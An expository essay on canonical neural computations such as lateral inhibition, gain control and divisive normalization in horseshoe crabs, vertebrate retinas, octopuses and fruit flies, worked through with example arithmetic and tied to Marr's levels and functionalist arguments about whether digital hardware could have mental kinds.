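# Canonical neural computations shared across phyla, and whether digital hardware can carry them out

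## Canonical computations and the argument built on them

A canonical neural computation is a standard operation that nervous systems apply in many regions, senses or species, whatever circuit performs it. The neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger set out the idea in 2012 by comparison with engineering, where a designer who has one good module, such as a transistor, copies it and chains the copies together. Brains seem to reuse modules too. Some of that reuse is anatomical, since areas of the cerebral cortex repeat much the same wiring. Carandini and Heeger were interested in repeated arithmetic, which different brain regions or species may carry out with different circuits.

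Most neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, and an experimenter can summarize a neuron's response as the number of pulses it fires per second. The responses of the cells that feed into it can also be expressed as numbers. In this literature, a computation is an arithmetic rule for getting the output number from the input numbers.

Carandini and Heeger counted two such rules as already established. One is linear filtering, in which a neuron multiplies each input *I* by a positive or negative weight *w* and adds the results, so that its driving input is *D* = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … For example, a visual neuron might have a weight of 1 for light at the centre of its patch of the scene and −½ for light on each side. Uniform light of strength 10 gives 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, while a spot of strength 20 with 10 on each side gives 20 − 5 − 5 = 10. The cell therefore responds to local differences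 in light but not to uniform light. Physiologists have found sums of this kind, at least approximately, in vision, hearing and touch.

Exponentiation raises the driving input to a power, *R* = *D*ⁿ, and acts as a soft threshold. With *n* = 2, inputs of 1, 5 and 10 become 1, 25 and 100, so the weakest input goes from a tenth of the strongest to a hundredth. This makes a neuron more selective, because stimuli that suit it poorly produce almost no response. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of mammalian vision, the exponents that fit the recordings mostly lie between 1 and 3.5 and average about 2.

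Carandini and Heeger proposed adding divisive normalization to these operations. In normalization, a neuron's driving input is in effect divided by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group of neurons. Their longer list also included coincidence detection (responding most when two signals arrive at the same time) and rules for learning associations. Aqil, Knapen and Dumoulin (2024), in *Computational model links normalization to chemoarchitecture in the human visual system*, use nearly the same definition and add that the brain adapts each operation to its needs by varying the parameters. The standard for sameness is therefore fairly loose, since two systems can have different weights and exponents and still count as running the same operation.

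*Where are the cores in this thing?* (Gardner, 2022) leaves open whether a short list of canonical computations exists. Nervous systems in very different animals share components, such as neurotransmitters and excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and broad goals, such as recognising patterns and making decisions. But evolution may have assembled ad hoc networks from these components, with no common principles of computation. At a 2019 symposium on the subject, 90% of attendees voted that evolution had probably conserved neural computations and circuits. The vote included only people interested enough to attend. It also asked about conservation, which implies shared ancestry, whereas a canonical operation can recur in different animals without being inherited from a common ancestor.

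### Three phyla

The relevant animals belong to three phyla, which are among the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom. Arthropods include insects, spiders and crabs. Chordates include all vertebrates, such as mice, owls, monkeys and people. Molluscs include snails, squid and octopuses.

The last common ancestor of insects and mammals lived about 550 million years ago, according to *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, the Max Planck Society's account of work by the neuroscientists Alexander Borst and Moritz Helmstaedter. Molluscs are on the insects' side of that split, so an octopus is no more closely related to a mouse than a fly is. Borst and Helmstaedter compared the circuits that flies and mice use to see motion and found the same broad plan in both. They left open whether the common ancestor already had the circuit (homology) or the two lineages evolved it separately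 (convergence).

### Marr's three levels

To claim that a fly and a mouse do the same thing with different parts, we need to separate what a system does from what it is made of. Neuroscientists usually do this with the scheme that Marr (1982) set out in *Vision* and illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so a machine that meets them has to add.

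The next level down is representation and algorithm. The register needs a notation for numbers and a procedure that suits it. With decimal notation, the usual procedure starts from the right and carries whenever a column exceeds 9. To add 17 and 25, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and arrives at 42. A machine that uses binary carries whenever a column exceeds 1, so it gets the same total by different steps.

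The lowest level is the hardware. Either transistors or a child with a pencil can carry out the right-to-left procedure. Marr's more unusual example was a computer that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe by a method that cannot lose.

Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled. The fact that a device adds does not determine which notation it uses, and the notation does not determine what the device is made of. But the hardware does affect which procedures suit a device. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while the conventional computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as logic gates, so procedures that do many things at once suit brains better than they suited those machines.

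Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that the levels are three kinds of question about one mechanism. People often misread them as a ladder of sizes, from molecules up to whole brains. Bechtel and Shagrir also insist that the top level includes the question of why the mechanism computes what it does, which many commentators drop. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that receives signals about how fast the eye should move and sends out signals about where it should be. The cells compute an integral, in the calculus sense, because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that computed some other function would send the eye to the wrong place.

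*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats normalization as a computational-level description that various mechanisms can implement. But the same equation may serve one purpose in smell and another in vision. If so, the two systems match on only part of Marr's computational level, which covers both what a system computes and why.

The scheme of levels came partly out of research on flies. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that he and the fly physiologist Werner Reichardt had first distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and that Marr then replaced behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio (1977) described four nearly independent levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. They wrote that the problem to be solved generally determines the computation, while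 the mechanisms depend on the available hardware and the algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware. By 2012, Poggio wanted to shift the emphasis to the links between levels, and thought a serious theory of vision should make predictions at several levels at once.

### What makes a state a mental state

Philosophers of mind raise a similar question about function and material for mental kinds, which are types of mental state or capacity such as pain, attention or seeing motion. For example, they ask what has to be true of a creature for it to be in pain.

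U.T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J.J.C. Smart developed the mind-brain identity theory in the 1950s. It holds that an experience just is a brain process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* illustrates this with lightning. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning, and it took theory and experiment to connect them, but lightning is nothing over and above the discharge. The version of the theory that matters here holds that each type of mental state is identical with one type of brain state.

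Functionalism defines a mental state by the role it plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some particular neural activity may play that role. On this view, if a silicon-based state played the same role in a Martian or an android, it would be in pain too.

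Multiple realization occurs when relevantly different physical mechanisms constitute the same kind. If mental kinds are multiply realized, one mental type corresponds to many physical types, but the identity theory requires a one-to-one correspondence. In *Mind, identity theory of*, Hill (2019) regards the dispute as undecided.

The classic argument for multiple realization, in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967), already involved molluscs. Putnam argued that the identity theorist must find a physical-chemical state that can occur in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, but not in any creature incapable of pain. The theory must do this for every psychological state, so it would fail if, for instance, a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but the physical state that goes with hunger differs between them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable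 that such a case would be found. He also acknowledged that evolution might conceivably have produced the same physical basis for pain twice, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells.

Putnam's case rested on a prediction about physiology. Canonical computations appear to offer a firmer basis, because physiologists have already measured these operations in distantly related animals and know something about the cells responsible.

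### The argument in five premises

Put the neuroscience and the philosophy together and they yield an argument about machines:

1. The same computation recurs in lineages that parted hundreds of millions of years ago.
2. Different nervous tissue performs it in different lineages.
3. So what matters about the operation is the computation, and not the tissue.
4. Mental kinds belong to that same level: a creature has them because of the computations it performs.
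5. Digital hardware can implement that level.

Therefore silicon can have those mental kinds.

Carandini and Heeger's claims go as far as premise 3. They noted that the mechanisms of normalization vary, and concluded that it is widespread because of what the computation achieves. They made no claim about minds in machines. Premise 4 is a computational form of functionalism. Different people hold different parts of the argument, and different kinds of evidence bear on each part.

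The evidence that a computation recurs across lineages (premise 1) comes mostly from neural recordings. Experimenters present controlled stimuli, measure the responses, and test whether one equation fits both lineages and fits better than its rivals. Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from neurophysiology. He put more trust in behavioural experiments that push perception to its limits, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

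To test whether the tissue differs (premise 2), researchers trace the wiring, block a neurotransmitter with drugs or silence a type of cell genetically, and see whether the operation survives. For normalization alone, *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* lists several proposed mechanisms, including synapses that weaken with use, inhibition of the incoming nerve endings, and circuits that amplify weak inputs more than strong ones. No experiment alone can settle how much two mechanisms must differ to count as relevantly different.

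Premise 3, which gives priority to the computation, is an inference, so its support depends on how well explanations work when they leave out the tissue. Marr, whom Pillow (2024) quotes, held that the computations behind perception depend more on the problems an animal must solve than on its hardware. Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from cell biology of an explanation that ignores the parts. Two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch that takes a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input drops well below that level. Models of gene regulation show this behaviour over a broad range of parameter values, whatever the two components are. Cases where the tissue alters the operation itself, for instance its speed or its reliability under noise, would be evidence against the premise.

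Premise 4, which places mental kinds at the level of computation, needs philosophical argument as well as comparisons between animals. We need to know whether creatures that share an operation also share the mental capacity, and whether the capacity changes when the tissue changes but the operation does not. A difference of scale also needs explaining. Putnam identified pain with a functional state of a whole organism, and added a condition to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain. A weighted sum takes place in one neuron or a small circuit. It is sub-personal, meaning that it belongs to a part of the creature, and a fly or a person has a great many of them running at once.

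The claim about digital hardware (premise 5) requires engineering tests and a theory of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one program can run on different kinds of computer, which is why early functionalists took the computer as their model of the mind. Engineers can compare a chip's outputs with a neuron's, including their timing, and can check how closely a machine that works in discrete steps approximates a continuous process. A close match would not settle whether the chip performs the neuron's operation or only calculates what the neuron would do.

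## Lateral inhibition and gain control in the eyes of three phyla

Physiologists studying the eye of the horseshoe crab *Limulus*, an arthropod, derived an early and unusually exact equation for lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Vertebrate eyes also have lateral inhibition, and they separately adjust to the overall level of light. This adjustment is a form of gain control, which keeps a neuron's output within a useful range. There is much less evidence from molluscs, because until recently nobody had managed to record from the part of the octopus brain that does most of this processing.

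### The horseshoe crab

*Limulus* has compound eyes, made up of hundreds of small units called ommatidia, each with its own facet and narrow field of view. In his 1967 Nobel lecture, Hartline explained that each ommatidium seems to act as a single receptor unit, since light on one facet produces impulses in just one optic nerve fibre. This makes the eye convenient to study, because an experimenter can isolate one fibre, light its facet, count the impulses, and then see whether light on other facets changes the count.

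Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff (1956), in *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus*, found that a steadily lit ommatidium fired more slowly when they lit its neighbours, and that close neighbours slowed it most. The impulses start in one cell of each ommatidium, the eccentric cell, whose axon runs through a mesh of nerve fibres linking the ommatidia. Cutting the links to an ommatidium abolished the inhibition, which showed that the mesh carried it, but Hartline and colleagues did not understand how the mesh was organised.

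They could still work out the arithmetic. Hartline and Ratliff (1958), in *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*, lit two groups of neighbours separately and then together. If the groups were too far apart to affect each other, their combined effect on the test ommatidium equalled the sum of their separate effects. If they were close enough to inhibit each other, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Both results follow from one equation for steady light:

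*r*ₚ = *e*ₚ − Σ *K*ₚⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *r*⁰ₚⱼ)

Here *r*ₚ is the firing rate of ommatidium *p*, and *e*ₚ is its excitation, the rate at which it would fire if it alone were lit. Once the firing rate *r*ⱼ of a neighbour *j* passes a threshold, *r*⁰ₚⱼ, that neighbour lowers *r*ₚ by an amount that depends on *r*ⱼ and the weight *K*ₚⱼ. The neighbours inhibit one another at the same time.

Take two ommatidia with excitations of 20 and 10 impulses per second. Suppose each inhibits the other with a weight of 0.2, and ignore the threshold. Then

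*r*₁ = 20 − 0.2*r*₂ and *r*₂ = 10 − 0.2*r*₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.96*r*₁ = 18, so *r*₁ = 18.75 and *r*₂ = 6.25. Inhibition slows both units but slows the weaker one more, so the ratio of their rates rises from 2 to 3.

Light now falls on a third ommatidium, also with an excitation of 20, that is close enough to exchange inhibition with the second but too far away to inhibit the first. The second drops to about 2.2. Because it now inhibits the first less, the first rises from 18.75 to about 19.6. Hartline and Ratliff saw this effect, which they called disinhibition, in real eyes. Someone who recorded only from the first ommatidium might think the distant light was exciting it.

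The equation also shows why lateral inhibition is useful at edges. In a hypothetical long row of ommatidia, each unit inhibits its two immediate neighbours with a weight of 0.2. The left half has an excitation of 20 and the right half 10. Far from the boundary, the two halves settle at about 14.3 and 7.1. The last unit on the bright side has one dim neighbour, so it receives less inhibition and fires at about 16.2. The first unit on the dark side has one bright neighbour, so it receives more inhibition and falls to about 5.3. The edge therefore stands out more in the optic nerve than it does in the light. Similarly, where a lighter area meets a darker one, people see a thin bright stripe on the lighter side and a thin dark stripe on the darker side, known as Mach bands.

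The equation leaves out timing. When Hartline and colleagues switched on a light next to an ommatidium that was already firing, the ommatidium's firing rate first dropped sharply, then partly recovered and settled at the lower steady level that the equation describes.

### Centre and surround in the vertebrate retina

In a vertebrate eye, photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Two other kinds of neuron, horizontal and amacrine cells, carry signals sideways across the retina.

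In 1953 Stephen Kuffler recorded from ganglion cells in cats and found that each responded to a small, roughly circular patch of the scene. For an on-centre cell, light in the middle of the patch raises the firing rate and light in the outer ring lowers it. An off-centre cell does the reverse. The usual model is a weighted sum of the light, with weights that follow a narrow bell-shaped curve minus a broader, shallower one. The three-point filter described earlier, with a weight of 1 in the middle and −½ on each side, is a crude version of an on-centre cell.

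The *Limulus* equation looks different because it subtracts the neighbours' responses instead of their inputs. But for steady light it can take the same form. Solving the two-unit case for any pair of excitations gives

*r*₁ = (*e*₁ − 0.2*e*₂) / 0.96 ≈ 1.04*e*₁ − 0.21*e*₂,

a weighted sum with a positive weight for the unit's own excitation and a negative weight for its neighbour's. A circuit in which signals only ran forwards could compute exactly the same thing. In Marr's terms, the two circuits would compute the same function by different algorithms, and steady firing rates alone could not show which one was at work. One would have to look at the timing or trace the wiring.

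The horseshoe crab *Limulus* and the cat share a pattern of weights but produce it with different structures. In *Limulus*, side branches from the axons of the output cells carry the inhibition, whereas vertebrates use separate interneurons. The match is also incomplete, because the optic nerve of the *Limulus* compound eye has no counterpart to the cat's off-centre cells, which fire when their patch gets darker.

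### Light adaptation

Light intensity varies about ten-billion-fold between an overcast night and a sunny day. Within one scene the range is usually much smaller, though still more than tenfold. The pupil and the division of labour between rods and cones handle some of this variation, and much of the rest is handled by light adaptation, in which cells adjust their sensitivity to the background light.

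Recordings from a turtle's cone, the type of photoreceptor that works in daylight, show how. Physiologists flashed lights of different intensities against backgrounds of different brightness. On any one background, the response rose with the intensity of the flash and then levelled off. On a logarithmic scale of intensity, a brighter background slid the whole curve to the right, so that its steepest part, where the cone is best at registering small changes, stayed near the background level. The following equation fits the curves well:

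*R* = γ*I* / (σ + *I* + *I*ₘ)

*R* is the response, *I* the intensity of the light, *I*ₘ the background intensity, γ the largest possible response and σ a constant. The response reaches half its maximum when *I* equals σ + *I*ₘ. If σ is 1, that happens at an intensity of 1 in darkness and at 100 on a background of 99. (In the general equation for divisive normalization, the pooled activity of other neurons takes the place of *I*ₘ.)

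Dividing by the background is useful because the light reaching the eye from a surface is the illumination multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light and black print 8%. Indoors, under 100 units of illumination, the paper sends 80 units towards the eye and the print 8. Outdoors, under 10,000 units, the paper sends 8,000 and the print 800. The print outdoors is ten times as bright as the paper indoors, yet it still looks black. In both settings, its intensity is one tenth that of the surrounding paper.

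The cone's equation recovers something close to that ratio. Define local contrast as the fractional difference from the background:

*C* = (*I* − *I*ₘ) / *I*ₘ, so that *I* = *I*ₘ(1 + *C*).

In bright conditions σ is too small to matter. Leaving it out and substituting for *I* gives

*R* ≈ γ*I*ₘ(1 + *C*) / [*I*ₘ(1 + *C*) + *I*ₘ] = γ(1 + *C*) / (2 + *C*).

The background intensity cancels. The response to the background alone (*C* = 0) is γ/2. Subtracting that leaves γ*C* / (4 + 2*C*), which is close to γ*C*/4 when contrast is low, as it typically is in natural scenes. A spot 20% brighter than its background adds about 0.045γ to the response whether the background is 100 or 10,000.

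This only works if the eye averages over a suitable area and time. If the area is too large, it includes regions with very different lighting, deviations from the mean become large, and the response is no longer proportional to contrast. If the area is too small or the time too short, random fluctuations in the photoreceptors make the average unreliable. In very dim light, σ dominates the denominator, so the response again follows absolute intensity.

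Much of light adaptation takes place inside individual photoreceptors, which become less sensitive under steady light without input from neighbouring neurons. Arthropod photoreceptors also adapt in this way. An eye can therefore have gain control without lateral inhibition, and finding one in an animal is not evidence for the other.

### Subtraction and division

The two operations affect a pattern of activity differently. In the *Limulus* example, subtraction turned excitations of 20 and 10 into responses of 18.75 and 6.25. If both excitations double, both responses double, to 37.5 and 12.5. Subtraction exaggerates the difference between the units, but their responses remain proportional to the overall level of excitation.

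When one excitation is twice the other, dividing each by their sum gives 0.67 and 0.33. Doubling both excitations leaves these values unchanged because the sum doubles too, so division removes the overall level but keeps the ratio between the units at 2. Subtraction can also silence a weak unit, whereas division can make its response smaller but not zero. With excitations of 20 and 3, the *Limulus* equation would give the second unit a negative rate, so it stops firing.

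An experimenter can distinguish subtractive from divisive inhibition by keeping the light on the neighbours fixed and varying the excitation of the test unit. Subtractive inhibition removes the same number of impulses at every level of excitation, whereas divisive inhibition removes more from a strong response than from a weak one. Hartline and colleagues found a roughly constant reduction in *Limulus*, which is good evidence for subtraction.

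But that result applies to firing rates. Over much of their working range, photoreceptors respond roughly to the logarithm of light intensity, so each tenfold increase in light adds about the same amount to the response. Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of a ratio. In base 10, for example, log 1,000 − log 100 = 3 − 2 = 1, which is log 10. A circuit that subtracts one firing rate from another may therefore be dividing one light intensity by another. We have to decide which quantity counts as the input before we can say whether two eyes perform the same operation.

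### Octopus, squid and cuttlefish

Cephalopods have camera eyes with a lens and a retina, much like ours, but their visual systems are laid out very differently. Sakurai, Kohtsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Lateralization of retinal structure correlated with behavioral lateralization in the oval squid*, note that the cephalopod retina contains only one type of neuron, the photoreceptor. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, sorted about 15,000 cells from squid retinas by which genes were active. They found two subtypes of photoreceptor, with different light-sensitive proteins, but no sign of the interneurons that are abundant in vertebrate retinas.

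A cephalopod's photoreceptors send their axons straight from the eye to the optic lobe, a large part of the brain just behind it. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily* (Liu, Liu et al., 2017) reports that the two optic lobes make up about two thirds of a cuttlefish's brain by mass. If cephalopods have centre-surround processing of the vertebrate kind, the optic lobe is the most likely place for it.

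Most of the case for such processing has come from anatomy. About a century ago Santiago Ramón y Cajal called the outer part of the lobe the "deep retina" because its layer of nerve fibres between two layers of cell bodies looked so much like the inner part of a vertebrate retina. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) also lists the likeness to a fish's retina among the striking resemblances between cephalopod and vertebrate brains. Liu and colleagues recount older experiments in which electrically stimulating the outer part of a cuttlefish's lobe had no obvious effect on behaviour, while stimulating the deeper part changed the pattern on the animal's skin. This suggests that the outer part processes images and the deeper part issues commands, but it doesn't show what computation the outer part performs.

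In the squid atlas, Gavriouchkina and colleagues identified 26 main cell populations in the adult optic lobe, including two that probably release GABA, a common inhibitory transmitter. They also found a chemical signal that seems to run from the lobe back to the retina. These cells and this signal could be part of lateral inhibition. But neurons use inhibition for many purposes, and gene activity can't show whether light on one patch of the retina weakens the response to light on the next.

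According to The Transmitter's *Cephalopods, vision's next frontier*, earlier attempts to record from neurons in the cephalopod optic lobe failed, partly because the cells are tiny and tightly packed, which made it hard to isolate the signal of any one neuron. Pungor, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe*, avoided this problem by using calcium imaging. They removed the eye and brain of a California two-spot octopus, kept them alive in cold salt water, and injected the optic lobe with a dye that glows more brightly when calcium enters active cells. A microscope recorded the glow while the eye faced a small screen showing flashing squares, drifting dots and moving bars.

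Some places in the lobe responded when a spot of the scene became lighter, and others when it became darker. Neighbouring places responded to neighbouring parts of the scene, so the lobe contains a map of what the eye sees. Most of the responses to darkening came from the deeper layers, where responses to light spots also favoured small spots more strongly than they did nearer the surface. Spot size affected the responses to light and dark spots differently, and Pungor and colleagues took this as a hint of circuitry specific to cephalopods.

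The octopus's preference for small spots is the closest anyone has come to measuring lateral inhibition in a cephalopod's visual brain. Two explanations fit the results equally well. A centre-surround cell should respond less once a spot spreads beyond its centre, and division would also reduce the response because a larger spot increases the pooled activity in the denominator. Separating the two would require holding a spot steady on the centre, varying the light around it, and measuring how much the response falls at different strengths of the central spot, as Hartline and colleagues did in *Limulus*.

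Resolution is a further difficulty, because Pungor and colleagues analysed squares of tissue 20 micrometres wide, centred on bright points in the image, and the cells in that region are so small that one square may well contain signals from several neurons. At that scale the map and the split between light and dark responses are reliable, but the weights of individual neurons are not. Even linear filtering, the simplest of the canonical operations, therefore has only indirect support in cephalopods.

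Gain control has better support, but in a different form. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (Hanke and Kelber, 2020) describes three ways in which the eye adjusts to light. The pupil closes, pigment moves within the retina, and the photoreceptors change in size. The pupil responds fastest. In the one animal whose pupil researchers measured in detail, its area shrank from 33 to about 4 square millimetres in bright light, getting halfway in about a second. That cuts the light by a factor of about eight, which is small compared with a ten-billion-fold range of light levels.

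The receptors' signals also show some evidence of adaptation. Octopus photoreceptors are sensitive to polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, and different receptors respond best to different directions. If each receptor adapted only to the light it absorbed, light polarized in one direction should mainly desensitize the receptors tuned to that direction. Recordings in a Stanford thesis, *Characterization of the visual system of octopus bimaculoides*, showed that the direction made no difference over longer periods of stimulation. The thesis concludes that the receptors communicate with each other within the retina much more than earlier researchers thought.

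If so, octopus photoreceptors may adjust to a shared signal, as in divisive normalization, without any interneurons in the retina. But the recordings came from groups of photoreceptors, and the connections between receptors are inferred from their shared adaptation. To show whether the adjustment amounts to division, researchers would need a family of curves like the turtle cone's, measured on a range of backgrounds. Hanke and Kelber found that nobody had properly studied even how well octopuses distinguish levels of brightness.

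Newer work has added little on these points so far. In *Neural responses to light stimulation in the octopus arm*, Chang and Hale (2025) recorded nerve activity in response to light, but in the arm's nerve cord, which responds to light on the skin. Sakurai and colleagues studied the eyes of five young squid and suggested that the eye an animal favours may be more sensitive to contrast. They based this on the structure of the photoreceptors' nuclei and a simulation of light passing through them, and did not measure contrast sensitivity.

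There seem to be no published measurements of the other canonical operations in the cephalopod visual system. Nobody has reported an exponent for an optic lobe neuron or fitted the normalization equation to its responses. Pungor and colleagues' films included moving dots and bars, but when The Transmitter visited the laboratory, they did not yet know whether individual neurons respond to the direction of movement. By then the images were clean enough to analyse cell by cell, and another group was starting to record from living squid. The University of Oregon's *What the alien brain of an octopus teaches us* (June 2026) suggested only that the octopus "may be using" some of the same image-processing algorithms as we do.

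## Divisive normalization in fly smell and mammalian vision

Divisive normalization has the same form as the turtle cone's equation, with the pooled activity of a group of neurons in place of the background light. The best evidence for it comes from the fruit fly's sense of smell and the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

### The equation

The usual form is

*R*ⱼ = γ*D*ⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ *D*ₖⁿ)

*R*ⱼ is the response of neuron *j*, and *D*ⱼ is its driving input, often a weighted sum produced by linear filtering. The sum in the denominator runs over the normalization pool, a large group of neurons that usually includes neuron *j*. The constant γ sets the largest possible response. The semi-saturation constant σ keeps the denominator above zero when nothing is active. It is also the driving input at which a neuron reaches half its maximum response if no other neuron in the pool receives input. The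 exponent *n* magnifies large inputs relative to small ones.

Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, describe two more terms that some versions need. Weights let some members of the pool count more than others, and a baseline term lets the pool suppress a neuron's spontaneous firing as well as its responses.

Vision researchers usually test the equation with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars. In a grating with a contrast of 20%, the lightest parts are 20% brighter than the average and the darkest parts 20% dimmer. Take a neuron that responds to vertical bars, with *n* = 2 and σ = 10%, and express its response as a fraction of γ. A vertical grating with a contrast of 20%, called the test, gives

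20² / (10² + 20²) = 400 / 500 = 0.80.

Now lay a horizontal grating with a contrast of 40%, called the mask, over the test. This neuron does not respond to horizontal bars, so the numerator stays the same. Other neurons in the pool do respond to them, so the mask adds 40² to the denominator:

400 / (100 + 400 + 1,600) = 0.19.

The response to an 80% test is 0.98 alone and 6,400 / 8,100 = 0.79 with the mask. The mask therefore removes about three quarters of the response to the weak test but only a fifth of the response to the strong one.

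Without the mask, the neuron reaches half its maximum at a contrast of 10%. With it, the neuron needs √(10² + 40²), or about 41%. Every other point on the curve moves by the same factor of 4.1, so an 80% test with the mask has the same effect as a 19% test without it. On a logarithmic scale of contrast the whole curve slides to the right, as the turtle cone's did on a brighter background. The ceiling stays at γ, because a strong enough test would swamp the mask. (A real grating cannot go beyond 100% contrast, where this neuron would reach 0.85 with the mask.)

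Physiologists call this input gain control because the mask acts as if it had turned down the input. Two alternatives are response gain control, in which the mask scales down the final response and so lowers its maximum, and subtraction, in which the mask subtracts a fixed amount. All three can cut the response to the 20% test from 0.80 to 0.19, but they then give different results for the 80% test.

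| | 20% test | 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Mask, input gain control | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Mask, response gain control | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mask, subtraction | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Dividing a finished response removes more impulses from a strong response than from a weak one, which was the test for division in *Limulus*. Input gain control here removes fewer from the strong response, because the contrast of the test stimulus is also in the denominator, and a high test contrast outweighs the mask. An experimenter who knew only the *Limulus* rule could mistake normalization for something else.

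### Smell in the fruit fly

To tell these models apart, experimenters must control a neuron's own input separately from the activity of its neighbours. The wiring of the fly's olfactory system makes this possible. A fruit fly has about 50 types of olfactory receptor neuron. All the neurons of one type send their axons to the same glomerulus, a small knot of tissue in the brain's antennal lobe, where they excite projection neurons, which carry the signal onwards. A projection neuron gets direct input from one glomerulus and lateral input, mostly inhibitory, from the others.

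Most odours activate several receptor types at once. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, found four "private" odours that each activate only one type. They checked this by recording from receptor neurons of other types and, where they could, by testing mutant flies that lacked the matching receptor. They also chose a "public" odour, pentyl acetate, which activates many receptor types but not those that feed the projection neurons they tested with mixtures. Varying the private odour changed a projection neuron's direct input, and varying the public odour changed the activity of other receptor types.

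They began with the private odours alone. As an odour became more concentrated, the projection neurons' responses rose steeply and then levelled off. The curves fitted the equation without the pool:

*P* = *P*ₘₐₓ *r*¹·⁵ / (*r*¹·⁵ + σ¹·⁵)

Here *r* is the firing rate of a receptor neuron and *P* that of the projection neuron, both measured as the increase over the resting rate. Three of the four glomeruli had almost the same constants, with a maximum of about 165 impulses per second and a σ between 12 and 16. A receptor neuron that fires 12 extra impulses per second can therefore drive its projection neuron to about 80. The fourth glomerulus needed a receptor rate of about 45 to reach half its maximum, but its response curve became as steep as the others when Olsen and colleagues blocked inhibition with drugs.

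They then added the public odour, pentyl acetate, in tests of two glomeruli, VM7 and DL5. For VM7 they tested 20 combinations of concentrations of the two odours. VM7 projection neurons responded less to their private odour as the concentration of pentyl acetate rose, although pentyl acetate had no effect on the receptor neurons that feed VM7. Blocking inhibition eliminated the suppression.

To see which kind of gain control this was, Olsen and colleagues added a suppression factor *s* to the equation:

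*P* = *P*ₘₐₓ *r*¹·⁵ / (*r*¹·⁵ + σ¹·⁵ + *s*¹·⁵)

They kept *P*ₘₐₓ and σ at the values from the private odours, so they had only one number left to fit for each concentration of the public odour. This input gain model fitted both glomeruli better than a response gain model and two subtractive models did. The public odour removed a larger share of the response to dilute private odours than to concentrated ones, as in the first row for the mask in the table. They also fitted the exponent to the data, trying values between 1 and 2. The best value was 1.5 for DL5 and 1.6 for VM7, and using 1.5 for both made little difference.

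An electrode in the antenna recorded a combined electrical signal that grows in proportion to the total firing of the receptor neurons, and *s* increased linearly with that signal. The line was about two and a half times as steep for VM7 as for DL5, so glomeruli differ in how strongly the rest of the population affects them. With VM7's constants, a total of 1,000 impulses per second across 24 receptor types raises the receptor rate needed for a half-maximal response from about 12 to about 60 impulses per second.

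If every glomerulus contributes a little to the pool, no single one should have much effect. Olsen and colleagues tested this with private odours for three other glomeruli. Each odour strongly activated one receptor type, at about 100 impulses per second, but only weakly suppressed VM7. However, the results do not show that every glomerulus inhibits every other one. Different receptor types tend to be active together, so a model in which each glomerulus was inhibited by only some of the others also fitted well.

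The fly's formula also differs slightly from the usual one, though researchers call both normalization. It sums the pooled inputs and then raises the total to a power, while the usual formula raises each input to the power before summing. For inputs of 30 and 40 and an exponent of 2, the fly's order gives 70² = 4,900, and the usual order gives 900 + 1,600 = 2,500.

The most convincing result was that the model predicted responses to odours that Olsen and colleagues had not used to build it. For each new odour, they measured the firing of the VM7 receptor neurons and the combined signal from the antenna. With every constant already fixed, the model used those two measurements to account for 95% of the variance in the VM7 projection neurons' responses (*r*² = 0.95). For DL5, *r*² was about 0.88. The response gain model predicted the new responses poorly. These predictions are stronger evidence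 than the original fits, because an equation with several adjustable constants can fit many curves.

### How division helps a fly to tell odours apart

Olsen and colleagues next asked what the operation might be good for. They simulated the projection neurons by applying their equations to existing measurements of how 24 receptor types respond to 176 stimuli. In the receptor data, an odour that strongly activated one type usually activated many others. The average correlation between two receptor types was 0.35, and a single factor, roughly the strength of the stimulus, accounted for 49% of the variance.

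Boosting weak signals within each glomerulus slightly raised the average correlation between channels, to 0.41. Adding input gain control lowered the correlation to 0.09 and cut the share of variance due to the main factor to 25%. The inhibition had to match the stimulus for this to work. When Olsen and colleagues shuffled the odours before calculating *s*, the benefit disappeared.

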